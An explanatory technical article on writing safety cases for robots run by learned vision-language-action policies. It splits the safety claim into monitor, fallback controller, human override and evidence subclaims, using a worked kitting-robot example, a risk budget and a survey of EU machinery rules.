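# Splitting a robot safety claim into monitor, controller, human override and evidence subclaims

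## Background: learned robot policies and safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Engineers have written safety cases for nuclear plants, railways and oil platforms for decades. Robot developers now face the same task for robots controlled by a learned policy, which is a program, trained on data, that turns sensor readings into motion commands. Nobody can inspect such a program and conclude that the robot will never strike a person, so the developer has to argue from several parts: a monitor that raises an alarm when danger is likely, a controller that keeps the robot in a safe state or returns it to one, a person who can intervene, and evidence that supports the claim about each.

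### How a learned policy differs from a programmed robot

A conventional industrial robot follows instructions that an engineer wrote, such as move to this point, close the gripper, and wait for the conveyor's signal. If the arm does something unexpected, the engineer can look for the line of code responsible. The code also shows in advance where the behaviour changes (signal present or absent, gripper full or empty), so a tester can try each branch.

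A learned policy gets its behaviour from training examples instead of hand-written lines of code. Its developers collect the examples, often by recording people steering the robot through a task, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the network's numerical parameters until its outputs resemble the recorded movements. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large learned policy that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put two hinges in the blue tray", and repeatedly outputs robot actions during the task. It may well handle a different instruction, or a tray that was not in its training examples, without reprogramming. This flexibility is the reason to buy a VLA, but it also makes the safety argument hard.

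*The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) traces the difficulty to the fact that developers who train a system on data never define its objectives directly. Nobody wrote "keep the gripper away from hands" into the VLA. It may keep the gripper away because the people in the recordings did, and it may stop doing so when a worker wears an unfamiliar glove. Safety engineers can't rule this out by reading the parameters, because researchers have no general method for translating billions of numbers into rules that an engineer could check.

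A finite set of tests cannot show that a learned policy will never fail. A small colour image, 224 pixels square with 256 levels in each of three colour channels, can take 256 to the power of 150,528 different values. Nearly all of those images are noise that no camera will ever record, but generalising from tests is difficult even for realistic images. With a programmed robot, one test can stand for every case that runs through the same branch of code. A learned policy has no such branches to sample, and good behaviour in one scene does not guarantee good behaviour in a scene that a person would find almost identical. Tests on a well-chosen sample can still support a claim about how often the policy fails.

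Autonomy alone does not create this problem. McDermid and colleagues cite London's Docklands Light Railway, which has a good safety record without a human in control. Barriers keep people off its tracks and a signalling system governs the traffic, so the engineers could define nearly everything the trains would meet. A robot that shares a workbench with people lacks that protection. They insist that established safety engineering still applies, including the search for any single fault that could cause an accident, but it needs additions for the learned parts.

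### Hazard, harm, risk and the safe state

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, defines a hazard as a potential source of injury or damage to health, and a risk as the combination of the probability and degree of such an injury or damage. Harm, in ordinary safety usage, is the injury itself. A moving robot arm is a hazard, and a broken finger is a harm. The risk depends on how often fingers come near the arm, how fast it moves and what it is holding. An arm carrying a blade can present a much greater risk than one carrying a foam block, even if both touch people equally often.

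None of these can be estimated for a robot in general, only for a robot in a particular operating domain, meaning the places, tasks, people and conditions for which the developer makes the safety claim. McDermid and colleagues point out that a humanoid robot in a retirement home may be physically the same machine as one in a factory, while the hazards and sensible precautions differ completely. They also warn against assuming that the robot will always stay inside its domain. For example, a school party might visit the factory, or low sun might blind a camera. The safety argument has to cover what the robot does in such cases.

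The robot usually goes to a safe state, a condition in which it no longer threatens anyone and can remain until somebody fixes the problem. For an arm bolted to the floor, this mostly means standing still. But a gripper that loses power may drop its load, and the Machinery Regulation forbids a design in which a held piece can fall or fly out. A wheeled robot may block a fire exit when it stops. A two-legged robot is a harder case because it falls over if its power is cut, perhaps onto the person the shutdown was meant to protect.

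### One near-collision, from sensor reading to stopped arm

The kitting robot in this invented example is a wheeled arm, run by a VLA, that gathers parts into trays beside human workers. All the numbers are illustrative. The arm is moving towards a parts bin at 0.5 metres per second when a worker reaches for the same bin from the other side, her hand also moving at 0.5 metres per second. The gap between gripper and hand shrinks by a metre every second.

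McDermid and colleagues model an autonomous system as a repeating cycle of sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. The incident fits this model, except that understanding and deciding may not be separate steps. In the sensing step, the cameras record an image and a depth sensor measures 0.4 metres between the gripper and the hand. Many older designs would then interpret the scene before choosing an action, with an explicit entry for "hand ahead" that an engineer could check. In a VLA, a single network may do both, taking in the images and instruction and producing a motion command. In this incident, the command is to continue towards the bin.

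A runtime monitor, which is separate from the policy, receives the same depth reading and raises an alarm because the distance is below the monitor's limit. The alarm comes 0.1 seconds after the reading, when the gap is down to 0.3 metres. Other monitors check for other signs of trouble, such as unfamiliar images.

The controller, meaning everything that commands motion, determines what happens next. It includes the learned policy, any safety filter that changes or blocks commands that would break a safety constraint, and a fallback controller, which is simpler than the policy and takes over after an alarm. Here the fallback controller brakes the arm evenly to a standstill in 0.2 seconds. In that time the arm travels another 0.05 metres and the worker's hand another 0.1, which leaves 0.15 metres between them. The gripper keeps hold of its part. If the worker keeps reaching, she will touch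 a stationary arm, which is much less serious than being hit by a moving one.

A colleague across the aisle has seen all this and is reaching for the stop button. The button is a human override, meaning any way for a person to stop, correct or take over the robot. Suppose he needs one second to notice, decide and press it. Without the monitor, the gripper would have touched the hand after 0.4 seconds, so he could not have prevented this contact. He could prevent others, for instance if the robot rolls slowly towards the wrong aisle and the monitor detects no problem.

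The worker is unhurt only because several conditions happened to hold. The depth sensor detected her hand, which it might have missed if she had worn a reflective sleeve. The brakes had not worn down. The distance limit allowed for the movement of her hand as well as the robot's arm. A developer who wants to claim that the robot is safe must defend each of these conditions in the safety case.

### The safety case and its two notations

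Most engineers cite the definition of a safety case in Defence Standard 00-56, a British military standard. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) quote it in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*. Under this definition, the argument has to show only that the system is safe enough for one named use in one named setting. Somebody must therefore state how much risk is acceptable, and the case no longer applies if the robot moves to a job or building it does not cover.

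The argument can be ordinary prose, but gaps are hard to see in a long prose argument, so most practitioners draw a diagram instead. One of the two usual notations is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which Tim Kelly developed in 1998. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026) lists its six elements. Goals are the claims to establish, strategies explain how a goal breaks down into smaller ones, and solutions are the evidence at the bottom of the diagram. Context defines what a goal or strategy means, assumptions state what has to hold, and justifications explain why a claim or step is acceptable.

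Here is a small GSN argument about one hazard of the kitting robot, in words instead of boxes:

- Goal: the gripper's fingers do not crush a worker's hand.
- Context: this model of gripper, at the kitting bench, among adult workers.
- Strategy: argue over each way in which the fingers could close on a hand.
- Sub-goal 1: when the policy commands the fingers to close, their force stays below a limit F.
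- Solution for sub-goal 1: a report of force measurements at the strongest possible command.
- Sub-goal 2: when the finger drive fails, the force also stays below F.
- Solution for sub-goal 2: a report of tests in which engineers deliberately caused drive faults.
- Assumption: the fingers close only on a command or through a drive fault.
- Justification: F lies below the force that injures a hand, according to the injury data in the risk assessment.

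If the measurements are sound, the force stays below F whatever the VLA commands, so the developer does not have to predict the policy's behaviour. The argument does not cover a hand caught between the gripper and the edge of the bench. That is a different hazard, because the whole arm can press on the hand, and it needs its own goal.

The line I would expect a reviewer to attack is the assumption.

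If the fingers can close in some third way, the top goal may be false even if both reports are flawless. The worked example in Yan and colleagues has the same weakness, because it breaks down "Control System is acceptably safe to operate" hazard by hazard and assumes that someone has identified all the hazards.

The other notation, Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), has fewer basic shapes. In the gripper example, the goals become claims and the test reports become evidence. The strategy becomes an argument, a node that explains why the lower claims are enough to establish the upper one. The assumption that only two ways exist can appear as a side claim, a statement that justifies that step, and the author must support it like any other claim. A careful author can express the same reasoning in either notation, and Yan and colleagues note that a common data format, the Structured Assurance Case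 Metamodel, supports both. The terms top claim (the statement the whole argument must support) and subclaim (a narrower statement that supports it) apply to both notations.

### Where safety cases came from

Habli and colleagues trace safety cases to the British nuclear industry, which adopted them in 1965 in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. The change was part of a move away from rules that prescribe particular measures. Instead, the regulator sets a goal, and the company that builds or runs the plant must show how it meets that goal. This approach rests on the theory that the company knows its own technology best and that detailed rules fall behind in a fast-moving industry.

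Other British industries adopted safety cases after their own disasters. The railways did so after the King's Cross escalator fire of 1987 and the Clapham accident of 1988, and offshore oil and gas did so after the Piper Alpha explosion, also in 1988. High-rise housing was the latest to follow, after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017. The original reasoning for safety cases applies fairly well to learned robots, since no regulator today could list measures that would make a VLA safe.

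Safety cases have a mixed record. After the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, a review drew attention to how a safety case can decay into paperwork that does little for safety. Critics also object that there is no robust evidence that safety cases work as a method of regulation. Habli and colleagues, who favour the method, concede that industries adopt it because the idea looks sensible, without conclusive proof that it is useful. A safety case should therefore reassure people only if its claims would survive a determined attempt to break them.

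### What the rules ask in late 2026

The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218:2025, which has two parts. Part 1, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, covers the robot as an "incomplete machine" and excludes medical robots, consumer products and service robots in places open to the public. Its topics include force limiting and "speed and separation monitoring", which is roughly what saved the worker at the parts bin. Part 2, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), covers integrating robots into working applications and cells. The scope statements of the two parts set no special conditions for learned safety functions and do not call for a safety case. The requirements themselves may differ, so a developer still has to check the clauses that apply to the robot in question.

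According to IBF Solutions, a company that sells compliance software, the European Commission listed both parts in the EU's Official Journal on 7 September 2026. A manufacturer who follows them is now presumed to conform to the legal requirements they cover. However, the listing falls under the Machinery Directive, which the Machinery Regulation replaces on 20 January 2027. For learned functions, IBF Solutions points to ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024, which describes risk factors and methods for using AI inside a safety function. As a technical report, it offers information but sets no requirements.

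There is no finished standard for robots that fall when they lose power. The project to write one, ISO 25785-1, was approved in May 2025. In February 2026, ZDNet Korea reported on a talk by Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3. She described a 36-month schedule, with publication planned for about May 2028, and said more than 120 experts from 17 countries were working on the standard. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), a summary of a trade-magazine guide, still listed it in September 2026 as unpublished and without an announced date. Its requirements for learned functions are still undecided. The kitting robot falls outside the project in any case, assuming that its wheeled base stays upright without power.

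The Machinery Regulation is a law that explicitly covers safety components, and systems built into machines, that rely on machine learning to perform safety functions and show "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists these among six categories that a third party must assess, so manufacturers cannot certify them on their own.

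Who has to comply depends on two phrases in that wording. One is "safety function", which means a function that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. On a natural reading, a learned person-detector that triggers the kitting robot's stop performs a safety function, and a VLA that only picks parts does not. But if the developer argues that people are safe because the VLA steers around them, the VLA seems to perform a safety function too. How a developer divides the safety argument may therefore affect which legal procedure applies.

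"Self-evolving" is less clear, because the regulation's list of definitions doesn't include it. It could mean only systems that keep learning in service. Intertek's *Self-evolving behaviour in machinery* takes the wider view that a model with parameters frozen after training may also qualify, if its training lets it respond flexibly to new inputs. Intertek is a certification firm that stands to gain from more certification, and its reading is not law. The meaning matters in practice because ordinary devices for detecting people are in a different list, and their manufacturers may assess themselves if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements.

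The regulation sets further requirements for the control systems of machines that have self-evolving behaviour and operate with varying levels of autonomy. Such a system must not take the machine beyond its defined task and movement space, and it must allow people to correct the machine at all times. It must also allow data on safety-related decisions to be recorded, and this data must be kept for a year.

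The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, removed machinery from the part of the AI Act whose high-risk requirements apply directly to products. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a briefing from EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, cautions that the effect will depend on what those additions contain. Until then, manufacturers may rely on standards made for the AI Act where they cover the relevant requirements.

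The Machinery Regulation requires a technical file, not a safety case. The file must contain the risk assessment, the protective measures taken to meet each applicable requirement, and the test results. For an autonomous machine whose safety-related operations depend on sensor data, it must also describe, where appropriate, the system's capabilities and limitations and the data and processes used to develop, test and validate it. A safety case would cite much the same documents, but under the regulation the manufacturer decides whether to connect them in a single explicit argument.

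## How to write the top claim and split it into four

"The robot is safe" makes a poor top claim because no test result can contradict it. If the kitting robot bruises a worker's elbow, its developer can reply that a bruise is not an injury, that the worker stood in the wrong place, or that the software has changed since. A usable top claim rules out these replies before testing starts.

### A claim that a test can contradict

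*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a robot team count how many of its governance requirements come with a test that somebody can run. "The robot shall yield to pedestrians" does not count until the team turns it into a measurement, such as the distance the robot keeps from a person.

The kitting robot's top claim, with illustrative numbers, could read: "In its released configuration, while gathering parts at the kitting benches among trained adult workers, the robot causes at most 1 harmful contact per 10,000 operating hours during its first year of service." The claim specifies a configuration, an operating domain, a harm, a rate and a period, each of which takes some work to define.

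The configuration consists of the arm, gripper, base, sensors, monitor, fallback controller and the VLA with its parameters frozen. Wang and colleagues treat a change to any safety-relevant component as creating a new unit, which the developer must assess again. On that view, retraining the VLA creates a new unit even if the arm stays the same.

The hard part of describing the operating domain is deciding how much detail to include. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office robot whose domain description lists "walls". Some laser sensors cannot detect a translucent wall, so the description has to mention the material. Similarly, a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area needs separate entries for children and adults. But too much detail produces more combinations than anyone can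 analyse. For the kitting robot, "workers" is probably too coarse if the depth sensor does not reliably detect reflective sleeves.

A harmful contact here means any contact between a person and the robot, or something it holds, that exceeds the injury limits in the risk assessment. This definition is more complicated than counting every touch, but it excludes harmless ones, such as a worker leaning on a parked arm. It also covers injuries that nobody reports.

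A rate that sounds strict for one robot can allow many harmful contacts across a fleet. A robot that works 4,000 hours a year would cause at most one harmful contact every two and a half years on average, and fifty such robots could cause twenty a year. The published methods leave others to decide whether this risk is acceptable. Hawkins and colleagues assume, without giving a number, that an acceptable definition of "sufficiently safe" already exists. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote a set of argument templates at the consultancy Adelard for the British defence laboratory Dstl. Their definition, which also gives no number, is that a system is acceptably safe when it meets its safety requirements well enough for the responsible people to sign it off.

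An average can also hide conditions in which the robot is much more dangerous. Suppose low sun affects 1% of the kitting robot's encounters with people, and every harmful contact happens then. The robot could meet its target while being a hundred times more dangerous than average whenever the sun is low. Wang and colleagues set separate limits for each safety-critical scenario, so that good results in easy conditions cannot make up for bad ones elsewhere. The kitting robot's developer could add a second limit to the top claim for any condition that the risk assessment singles out.

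The period matters because brakes wear and lenses get dirty. If a claim has no end date, the reader has to assume that the evidence from the first month will hold indefinitely.

### Hazards first, components underneath

A developer can split the top claim by life-cycle stage, component or hazard. Bloomfield and colleagues first split by life-cycle stage. Their top claim, that the system is acceptably safe, rests on three others: the requirements capture all the necessary safety behaviour, the system meets them when it is deployed, and it will continue to meet them. This split resembles the three-part safety case common in British defence, and it requires the developer to make a claim about future operation. But each of the three claims still covers every hazard and component, so the developer needs to split it further before a test can provide evidence about it.

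Dividing an argument by stage can also separate decisions that depend on each other. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) make this objection in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* to proposals for separate safety cases at different stages of frontier AI development, such as one for pretraining alone. They argue that a system is safe to release because its developers made careful decisions throughout, and that testing at the end is only one part of the argument. The objection applies only weakly to the templates, because it isn't about robots and because Bloomfield and colleagues keep the stages inside one case. But decisions at different stages depend on each other in robots too. For example, if no recorded demonstration shows a gloved hand, the monitor will have to catch more errors when workers wear gloves.

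Splitting the claim by component suits how companies work, since one team usually builds the monitor and another the controller. But "the monitor works" means little until someone specifies what the monitor must detect. A monitor that measures the distance from gripper to hand may detect every hand and still give no warning that a hinge is slipping out of the gripper.

A split by hazard supplies this missing information. Hawkins and colleagues first divide the top claim into safety inside the defined operating context and safety outside it. Inside that context, they argue that the developer has identified the hazardous scenarios and dealt with each one. A "safe operating concept" specifies how the robot must behave in order to deal with these scenarios, and they then trace the resulting requirements down through each level of the design. Feakins and colleagues likewise want the safety case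 to reflect the work of finding hazards and reducing risks.

The component split belongs under the hazard split, because the same component has a different job under each hazard. When the kitting robot is about to strike someone, the fallback controller should stop the arm. When a part is slipping, the gripper must keep its hold, and a sudden stop may make the slip worse. A robot that has halted in front of a fire exit is a hazard because it is standing still.

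This arrangement is repetitive because the same brake test will support claims under several hazards. The developer can cite the same report each time if somebody checks that it applies to the claim. For example, a brake test with an empty gripper does not show how the arm stops when it is carrying a heavy tray.

The split used by Hawkins and colleagues also shows a gap in the kitting robot's top claim, which covers only trained adults at the benches. A companion claim has to cover the visiting school party. It would state that the robot recognises when it has left its operating domain, makes that transition safely and then follows a strategy that keeps the risk low.

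### From a warehouse accident to eight requirements

*Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026), from an MIT workshop in March 2026, gives a worked example of hazard analysis for a wheeled warehouse robot that carries goods among people at up to 2 metres per second. Negri, who heads a robotics safety centre at Amazon Robotics, used System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which looks for commands that would be dangerous in a particular context, whether or not any component has failed.

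He began with three losses, the worst being a worker injured or killed by the robot. One hazard that could cause this loss is the robot touching a worker or coming very close. From this hazard he derived the system-wide constraint that the robot must always stay further from a person than its braking distance. He then asked how the motion controller could break this constraint. One way is by failing to issue a stop command while a person is within braking distance.

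The next step was to find out why the command might be missing. In one scenario, a passing robot blocks the laser sensor for 67 milliseconds and a worker steps into the blind spot. In another, staff wear yellow vests that do not match the perception system's training data. Nothing is broken in the second scenario, so a search for component faults would probably miss it.

The analysis produced eight requirements with numerical acceptance criteria. After detecting a person within braking distance, the controller must issue a stop command within 100 milliseconds in 95% of cases, and never later than 150 milliseconds. The perception system must detect at least 98% of hazards across 50,000 scenarios. If one type of sensor fails, the robot must still detect people in at least 99% of tested scenarios.

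Every requirement traces back to a loss, so a reviewer can check the chain for gaps. Negri's chain appears to have one. His constraints limit the robot to 1 metre per second within 2 metres of a person. But as worded, the requirement he links to this limit makes the robot slow down only when it meets unfamiliar inputs or its perception deteriorates, not when a person is near. A robot with working sensors could meet that requirement and still pass a worker too fast.

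The numbers are also targets. Negri presented the design as a proposed framework, with simulation under way and a 30-day pilot of ten robots not yet scheduled. He said the new architecture satisfied all eight requirements, but at that stage this could only mean that the design included something to address each one.

### Four subclaims for one hazard

For the kitting robot, take the hazard that the moving arm, or a part it is holding, strikes a person. The four subclaims could read as follows, with illustrative numbers:

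- Monitor: when the VLA commands a motion that would strike a person, the runtime monitor raises an alarm early enough for the fallback controller to prevent a harmful contact.
- Controller: the VLA commands such a motion in at most 1% of encounters with people, and after an alarm the fallback controller stops the arm within 0.2 seconds and keeps it stopped.
- Human override: anyone at the benches who sees the robot misbehaving can stop it, and it stays stopped until an authorised person restarts it.
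- Evidence: the tests, records and analyses behind the other three subclaims describe this configuration in this operating domain, and they are trustworthy and extensive enough to support the stated numbers.

The controller subclaim covers both a learned policy that may err once in a hundred encounters and a simple braking routine that must hardly ever fail. They belong together because both command motion, but they need separate tests. The human override subclaim has no number for this hazard, because a person would press the stop button too late to prevent a fast strike. It would need one if the hazard were the robot rolling slowly into the wrong aisle.

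### The risk budget

The top claim allows 1 harmful contact in 10,000 hours. At 20 encounters an hour, the robot meets people 200,000 times in that period, so at most 1 encounter in 200,000 (5 in a million) may end in a harmful contact.

If the VLA commands dangerous motion in at most 1% of encounters, those 200,000 encounters contain at most 2,000 dangerous commands. Each one is a demand on the protection, meaning the monitor and the fallback controller acting together. Only one of the 2,000 may end in a harmful contact, so protection may fail on at most 5 in 10,000 demands. The same budget as a formula is:

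harmful contacts per hour = encounters per hour × chance of a dangerous command × chance that protection fails

With the illustrative numbers, 20 × 0.01 × 0.0005 gives 0.0001 harmful contacts per hour, or one every 10,000 hours. The last factor has to be the chance of failure when the VLA has already gone wrong. A monitor that works well in ordinary scenes may do worse then, because whatever caused the VLA's error may also cause the monitor to fail.

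The two protective parts share the allowance. If the monitor alone missed 5 in 10,000 demands, the fallback controller could never fail.

The budget overstates the risk by treating every failure of protection as a harmful contact, since some of those motions would miss the person or touch them lightly. But it also omits some risks. The top claim covers every kind of harmful contact, including a hand crushed in the gripper, while the calculation assigns the whole allowance to dangerous commands that lead to a strike. That leaves nothing for a drive fault that moves the arm without a command, or for an arm that hits a second worker as it brakes. If the developer reserved a tenth of the allowance for such cases, protection could fail on no more than 4.5 in 10,000 demands.

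A budget also lets a reviewer judge whether a component target is strict enough. Negri requires 98% detection. If the kitting robot's protective system failed on 2% of demands, it would fail 40 times as often as its budget allows. This comparison does not show that Negri's target is wrong, because the robots and the measures differ. To judge the target, a reviewer would need to know how often the warehouse robot depends on a detection to avoid a collision and what accident rate its developer will accept.

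The formula shows how much the argument relies on the learned policy. Without any credit for the VLA's good behaviour, we would have to assume a dangerous command in every encounter. Protection could then fail only 5 times in a million, which is a hundred times stricter than the limit with that credit. A policy-independent barrier works whatever the policy commands, so the argument for it doesn't need this credit.

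The limit on the kitting robot's gripper force is such a barrier, because it holds even for the strongest command the VLA can give. The monitor and fallback controller could be built independently of the VLA, with their own sensor and processor, but the strike argument would still depend on the VLA through the 1%. If retraining raised this figure to 2%, the robot could cause twice as many harmful contacts even though its protection had not changed.

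Wang and colleagues describe a hypothetical workstation where the required distance between robot and worker is 1.9 metres but the layout allows only 1.5. The team can address this without a better policy by lowering the robot's speed, improving its brakes, moving the sensors that detect people, restricting the shared space or putting up a physical barrier. The developer of the kitting robot could reduce the number of encounters by moving the bins that robots and workers both use, which would make every other number in the budget easier to meet.

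### The side claims that hold the split together

All four subclaims can be true while the top claim is false, so the argument also needs side claims that state what else must hold. Bloomfield and colleagues often leave side claims out of their diagrams to save space, but they warn that a real case has to state and justify them. Their template for a monitored sensor contains claims about the sensor, the guards that check it and the recovery actions. They consider this structure unremarkable, because the difficult reasoning lies in the side claim that the three together produce the required behaviour.

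One side claim for the kitting robot is that its list of hazards is complete. Nobody can prove this for an open workplace, but the developer can search for hazards systematically. Hawkins and colleagues describe a hazardous scenario as a combination of what the robot is doing, the state of its surroundings and the decision it makes. For example, the kitting robot is reaching for a bin, a worker is reaching for the same bin in low sun, and the VLA decides to continue. The developer can generate more candidate scenarios by varying one element at a time. Experienced people from different backgrounds can then review the operating scenarios, and the developer can compare the list with what robots encounter in service.

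The parts must also not interfere with each other. If the monitor shares a processor with the VLA, a crowded scene may slow both. Negri describes a case with 15 people and 8 robots in which every component meets its own specification but the total delay reaches 116 milliseconds, more than the 100 he allows for most stop commands. Interference can also come from overzealous guards, which Bloomfield and colleagues list as a possible source of unsafe behaviour in the wider system. If a kitting robot stops every few minutes for no reason, workers may learn to reach past it while it is stationary.

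Handovers between the parts need their own side claim. After an alarm, the fallback controller must take command and the VLA must lose it, and after a person presses stop, neither may start the arm again. In one of Negri's scenarios, radio interference blocks an emergency stop command and the robot does not detect that it missed one. He therefore requires the robot to acknowledge each safety command within 10 milliseconds, with up to three repeats if it does not. He also lists it as unsafe for a robot to resume moving because its perception confidence has recovered while a person is still only 0.8 metres away. Testing only the alarm would miss this error, because the danger comes after a successful stop.

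The remaining side claim is that the alarm leaves enough time to act. In the near-collision at the parts bin, the arm stopped with 0.15 metres to spare. Since the gap was closing at 1 metre per second, the alarm could have come up to 0.15 seconds later without a moving arm touching the worker. This margin depends on her hand moving at 0.5 metres per second. At 1 metre per second, her hand would have reached the gripper just as the arm stopped, and a faster hand would have met a moving arm. This could happen even if the monitor and brakes performed as before, so the side claim has to state the fastest approach it covers.

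The margin can also shrink in service. Wang and colleagues give an example in which a robot needs 1.90 metres of separation from a person. After its reaction time grows by 60 milliseconds, its brakes weaken and its position measurements become less certain, it needs about 2.86 metres. An operator still using the original figure would accept 2 metres, which is about 0.86 metres too close.

### Is evidence a subclaim?

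The monitor, controller and human override subclaims describe the robot and the people around it, while the evidence subclaim describes the reasons for believing the other three. If the evidence subclaim fails, the top claim loses its support but does not become false, since a robot whose test reports are all forged may still never hurt anyone.

The risk budget therefore has a factor for the VLA's errors and one for failures of protection, but none for evidence. A developer who judged the evidence "95% trustworthy" and multiplied that figure into the formula would confuse a property of the test programme with the chance of an accident.

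Hawkins and colleagues instead attach confidence arguments to particular points in the case. They mark each point with a small black square, called an assurance claim point in Goal Structuring Notation. For example, a square on the list of hazardous scenarios leads to a separate argument that the list is complete and correct. This limits the main diagram to claims about the system and links each doubt to the item it concerns. A reviewer who distrusts the kitting robot's brake measurements can follow the square on that step to the calibration records.

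Writing a separate confidence argument at every step leads to repetition. Suppose the kitting robot's developer uses one simulator to test the VLA, the monitor and the fallback controller. The case for trusting the simulator then appears at least three times, and the versions may become inconsistent as engineers update them. A reader who follows only the main diagram may also miss the confidence arguments.

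Bloomfield and colleagues allow both arrangements. Wherever evidence enters the case, they distinguish the claim that a report purports to demonstrate something from the claim that the report is trustworthy. When the same grounds for trust apply across much of the case, they suggest moving those grounds into a top-level claim. They also warn of a regress, because evidence about the quality of evidence must also be trustworthy.

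The kitting robot's developer would do best to combine the two. The evidence subclaim can cover what the tests share, such as the simulator, the records of which software version was tested, and the independence of the testers. Doubts about a single step, such as whether the brake tests used a heavy enough tray, belong at that step. Without these local arguments, an evidence subclaim can easily become a general assurance that the company tests carefully, which doesn't help a reviewer assess the 5 in 10,000 figure.

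### Instructions, people and the published patterns

The monitor and controller subclaims do not yet identify the source of a dangerous command. One source is the instruction itself, because a VLA acts on language. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents two reusable argument patterns for this problem, one to support the claim that the vehicle rejects dangerous instructions and one to support the claim that it accepts safe ones. Both patterns divide the argument by driving situation, because an instruction to reverse may be harmless in an empty car park but deadly with a pedestrian behind the car. The paper's hazard analysis lists nine situations, including intersections, overtaking and reversing.

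The paper applies the patterns to one system, SimLingo, in the CARLA driving simulator. The top goal is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use, and it specifies no accident rate. The paper's stated reason for including the acceptance of safe instructions is that a vehicle that refuses them would collect too many penalty points, which is a concern about the simulator's scoring. A better reason applies to the kitting robot. A worker whose sleeve is caught may tell it to let go, and refusing would be dangerous. The developer can include instructions in the four-way split by listing the permitted ones in the operating domain and measuring the VLA's 1% over a realistic mixture of them, including careless ones.

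The four structures divide the problem differently:

| Structure | First split | Monitor | Person | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomfield and colleagues | Valid requirements, met at deployment and later | Detailed template | Left for future work | Trust argued where evidence enters, or in a separate top-level claim |
| Hawkins and colleagues | Inside and outside the operating context | Claim about recognising the edge of the context | Shares defined duties or takes control | Confidence arguments at marked points |
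| Yu and colleagues | Functions, then driving situations | None among the listed functions | Gives instructions | Attached to the lowest goals |
| Negri | Losses, then hazards | Part of a runtime supervisor | Sees live safety indicators and can override | A validation method for each requirement |

The column on people has the least material. Hawkins and colleagues require the developer to define who is responsible for what when a person supervises the robot, and they treat planned human control as operation outside the autonomous context. Negri's design includes a manual override, but only one of his eight requirements is assigned to the human operator, and it concerns live indicators and an investigation within 24 hours when they deteriorate. None of his acceptance criteria sets a limit on how long it may take a person to stop the robot. The developer of the kitting robot can therefore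 borrow much of the monitor argument from Bloomfield and colleagues and the treatment of hazards from Hawkins and colleagues, but will have to write most of the human override subclaim from scratch.

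## How to state and test the runtime monitor claim

The kitting robot's monitor subclaim requires an alarm "early enough for the fallback controller to prevent a harmful contact". Nobody can test that wording until the developer replaces "early enough" with a time, states how many alarms the monitor may fail to raise, and limits how often the robot may stop unnecessarily.

### The claim in full

A testable version of the claim, with illustrative numbers, could read: "This claim covers the released configuration at the kitting benches, with a person's hand approaching at up to 1 metre per second. When the VLA commands a motion that would strike the person, the monitor raises an alarm within 0.1 seconds of the gap closing to 0.4 metres. It misses at most 4 in 10,000 such cases and raises at most 1 false alarm per operating hour."

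The 0.1-second deadline depends on how far the arm and hand move while the fallback controller stops the arm. After an alarm, the arm takes 0.2 seconds to stop and travels 0.05 metres, while a hand moving at 1 metre per second covers 0.2 metres. The alarm must therefore come while the gap is at least 0.25 metres. Since the gap closes at 1.5 metres per second, it shrinks from 0.4 to 0.25 metres in 0.1 seconds. A later alarm counts as a miss, even though the monitor detected the danger.

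Because of this deadline, the monitor claim depends on the brakes. If wear lengthened the stop to 0.3 seconds, the arm and hand together would cover 0.375 metres during braking, and the monitor would have less than 0.02 seconds to raise the alarm. The alarm would then come too late in nearly every fast approach, even though the monitor itself had not changed.

Protection may fail on no more than 5 in 10,000 demands in total. The monitor's limit is 4 in 10,000, which leaves 1 in 10,000 for the fallback controller, whose braking routine is much simpler and should be easier to make reliable.

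The developer also has to list the kinds of demand. The wording above covers a hand that approaches a moving arm, but not an arm that starts to move when a hand is already 0.2 metres away, because that gap starts below 0.4 metres and never closes to it. The claim needs a separate line for this case, perhaps one that requires an alarm before the arm moves.

A false alarm stops the robot when no harmful contact would have followed. One false alarm per hour amounts to 5% of the robot's 20 hourly encounters, assuming that false alarms happen only near people. The VLA commands a dangerous motion in at most 1% of encounters, or once every five hours, so a monitor that meets its claim may produce five false alarms for every correct one. The developer cannot tell from the risk budget what rate workers will tolerate, and has to find out in trials with the people who will share the benches.

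### Three kinds of guard

A monitor usually combines several checks, because no single check responds to every demand. Bloomfield and colleagues divide them into environmental, health and behaviour guards.

An environmental guard checks whether the surroundings still match the operating domain. On the kitting robot, it could raise an alarm when low sun floods the camera or when someone much shorter than an adult enters the aisle. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated car with such a check. The car braked whenever image contrast fell below a limit, as it might in fog.

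This kind of guard misses errors a model makes in ordinary conditions. In another of their experiments, an image classifier labelled only 79% of normal test pictures correctly. A guard that detected every altered picture would still have let through the errors on the other 21%.

A health guard checks the model and the computer that runs it. It may check for late outputs, unusual values inside the network, or wide differences between several actions that the VLA generates from the same image. It can miss an error that the network makes consistently. For example, if no training recording showed a gloved hand, the VLA may command the same steady motion towards the glove every time.

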